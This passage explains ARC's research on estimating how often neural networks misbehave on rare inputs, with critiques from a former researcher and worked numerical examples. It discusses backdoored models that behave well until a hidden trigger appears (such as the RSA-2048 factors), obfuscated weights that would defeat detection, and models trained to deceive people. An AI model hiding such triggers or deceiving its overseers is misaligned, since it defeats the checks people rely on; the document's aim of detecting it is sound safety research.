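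ARC's current idea for advice is to describe trained weights as a typical draw from some more structured distribution, which would let a trained network be treated as a new kind of random one. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. It also says that the advice may have to come from watching the training process. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, and weights scrambled this way would defeat any method that saw only the final network. Hilton makes a similar point about backdoors, hidden triggers planted in a model, which an estimator may have no efficient way to detect unless something points them out.

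### Triggers and real data

Matolcsi (2025), a former ARC researcher, is sceptical of this work in *Low Probability Estimation*. His greatest doubt is whether the methods work at all. At the time, the main experimental evidence was Wu and Hilton's test, in which the extrapolation method did worse than importance sampling. The other result was a theorem in a toy setting, which he had worked on and thought unlikely to apply to real models. The 2026 paper is much better evidence than either, but only for random weights, so his doubt still stands for trained networks.

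He also argues that even a perfect estimator would miss some triggers. Suppose a model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Any input distribution we can write down today gives those factors an extremely small probability. The trigger's correct firing rate is therefore almost zero, even though the model is certain to act on it once the factors become known. Matolcsi writes that ARC accepts the problem and expects to need more sophisticated versions of the method, but that he knows of no proposed solution. Hilton suggests describing a distribution indirectly, for example as all inputs that a hash function maps to a long string of zeros. An estimator might be able to use such a description even if nobody could produce one of the inputs.

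Another objection is that the weights may contain no information about how properties of the inputs are correlated. Suppose a model misbehaves only on prompts that are extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties were independent, the rate of misbehavior would be (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion. If they always occurred together, it would be 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. According to Matolcsi, ARC's answer is that an estimate only has to reflect what the model itself has learned about such correlations. He considers this reasonable but doubts that it would give useful predictions of how often a deployed model misbehaves, and he never found a clear meaning for what a model "knows".

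By 2026, ARC had a more definite answer. *A Mike's-Eye View* proposes learning about the data from samples and analysing only the model mechanistically. Training may have shaped the model's weights to look good to people, or even to deceive them, but nothing has shaped the data in that way. For example, if the inputs follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean, one can estimate the mean from samples, then calculate the firing rate from that estimate and the weights. This gives a smaller error than running the same samples through the network and averaging, though both errors shrink at the same rate as the sample grows. ARC acknowledges that it has spent very little time on the problem.

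Suppose a researcher knows that the 8-of-20 unit's 20 features are independent and equally common, but not how common they are. The researcher can estimate the feature probability from about 2,100 recorded inputs and use it to calculate the unit's firing rate with a 10% standard error. Counting firings would take 240,000 inputs to reach the same precision.

Now suppose each feature is on with probability 0.05 in half of the inputs and 0.15 in the other half. Each is still on 10% of the time overall, and the correlation between any two is only 0.028. The unit's true rate rises to 29.6 in 10,000, but a calculation that assumes independence still gives 4.2, about seven times too low, and recording more inputs does not correct the error.
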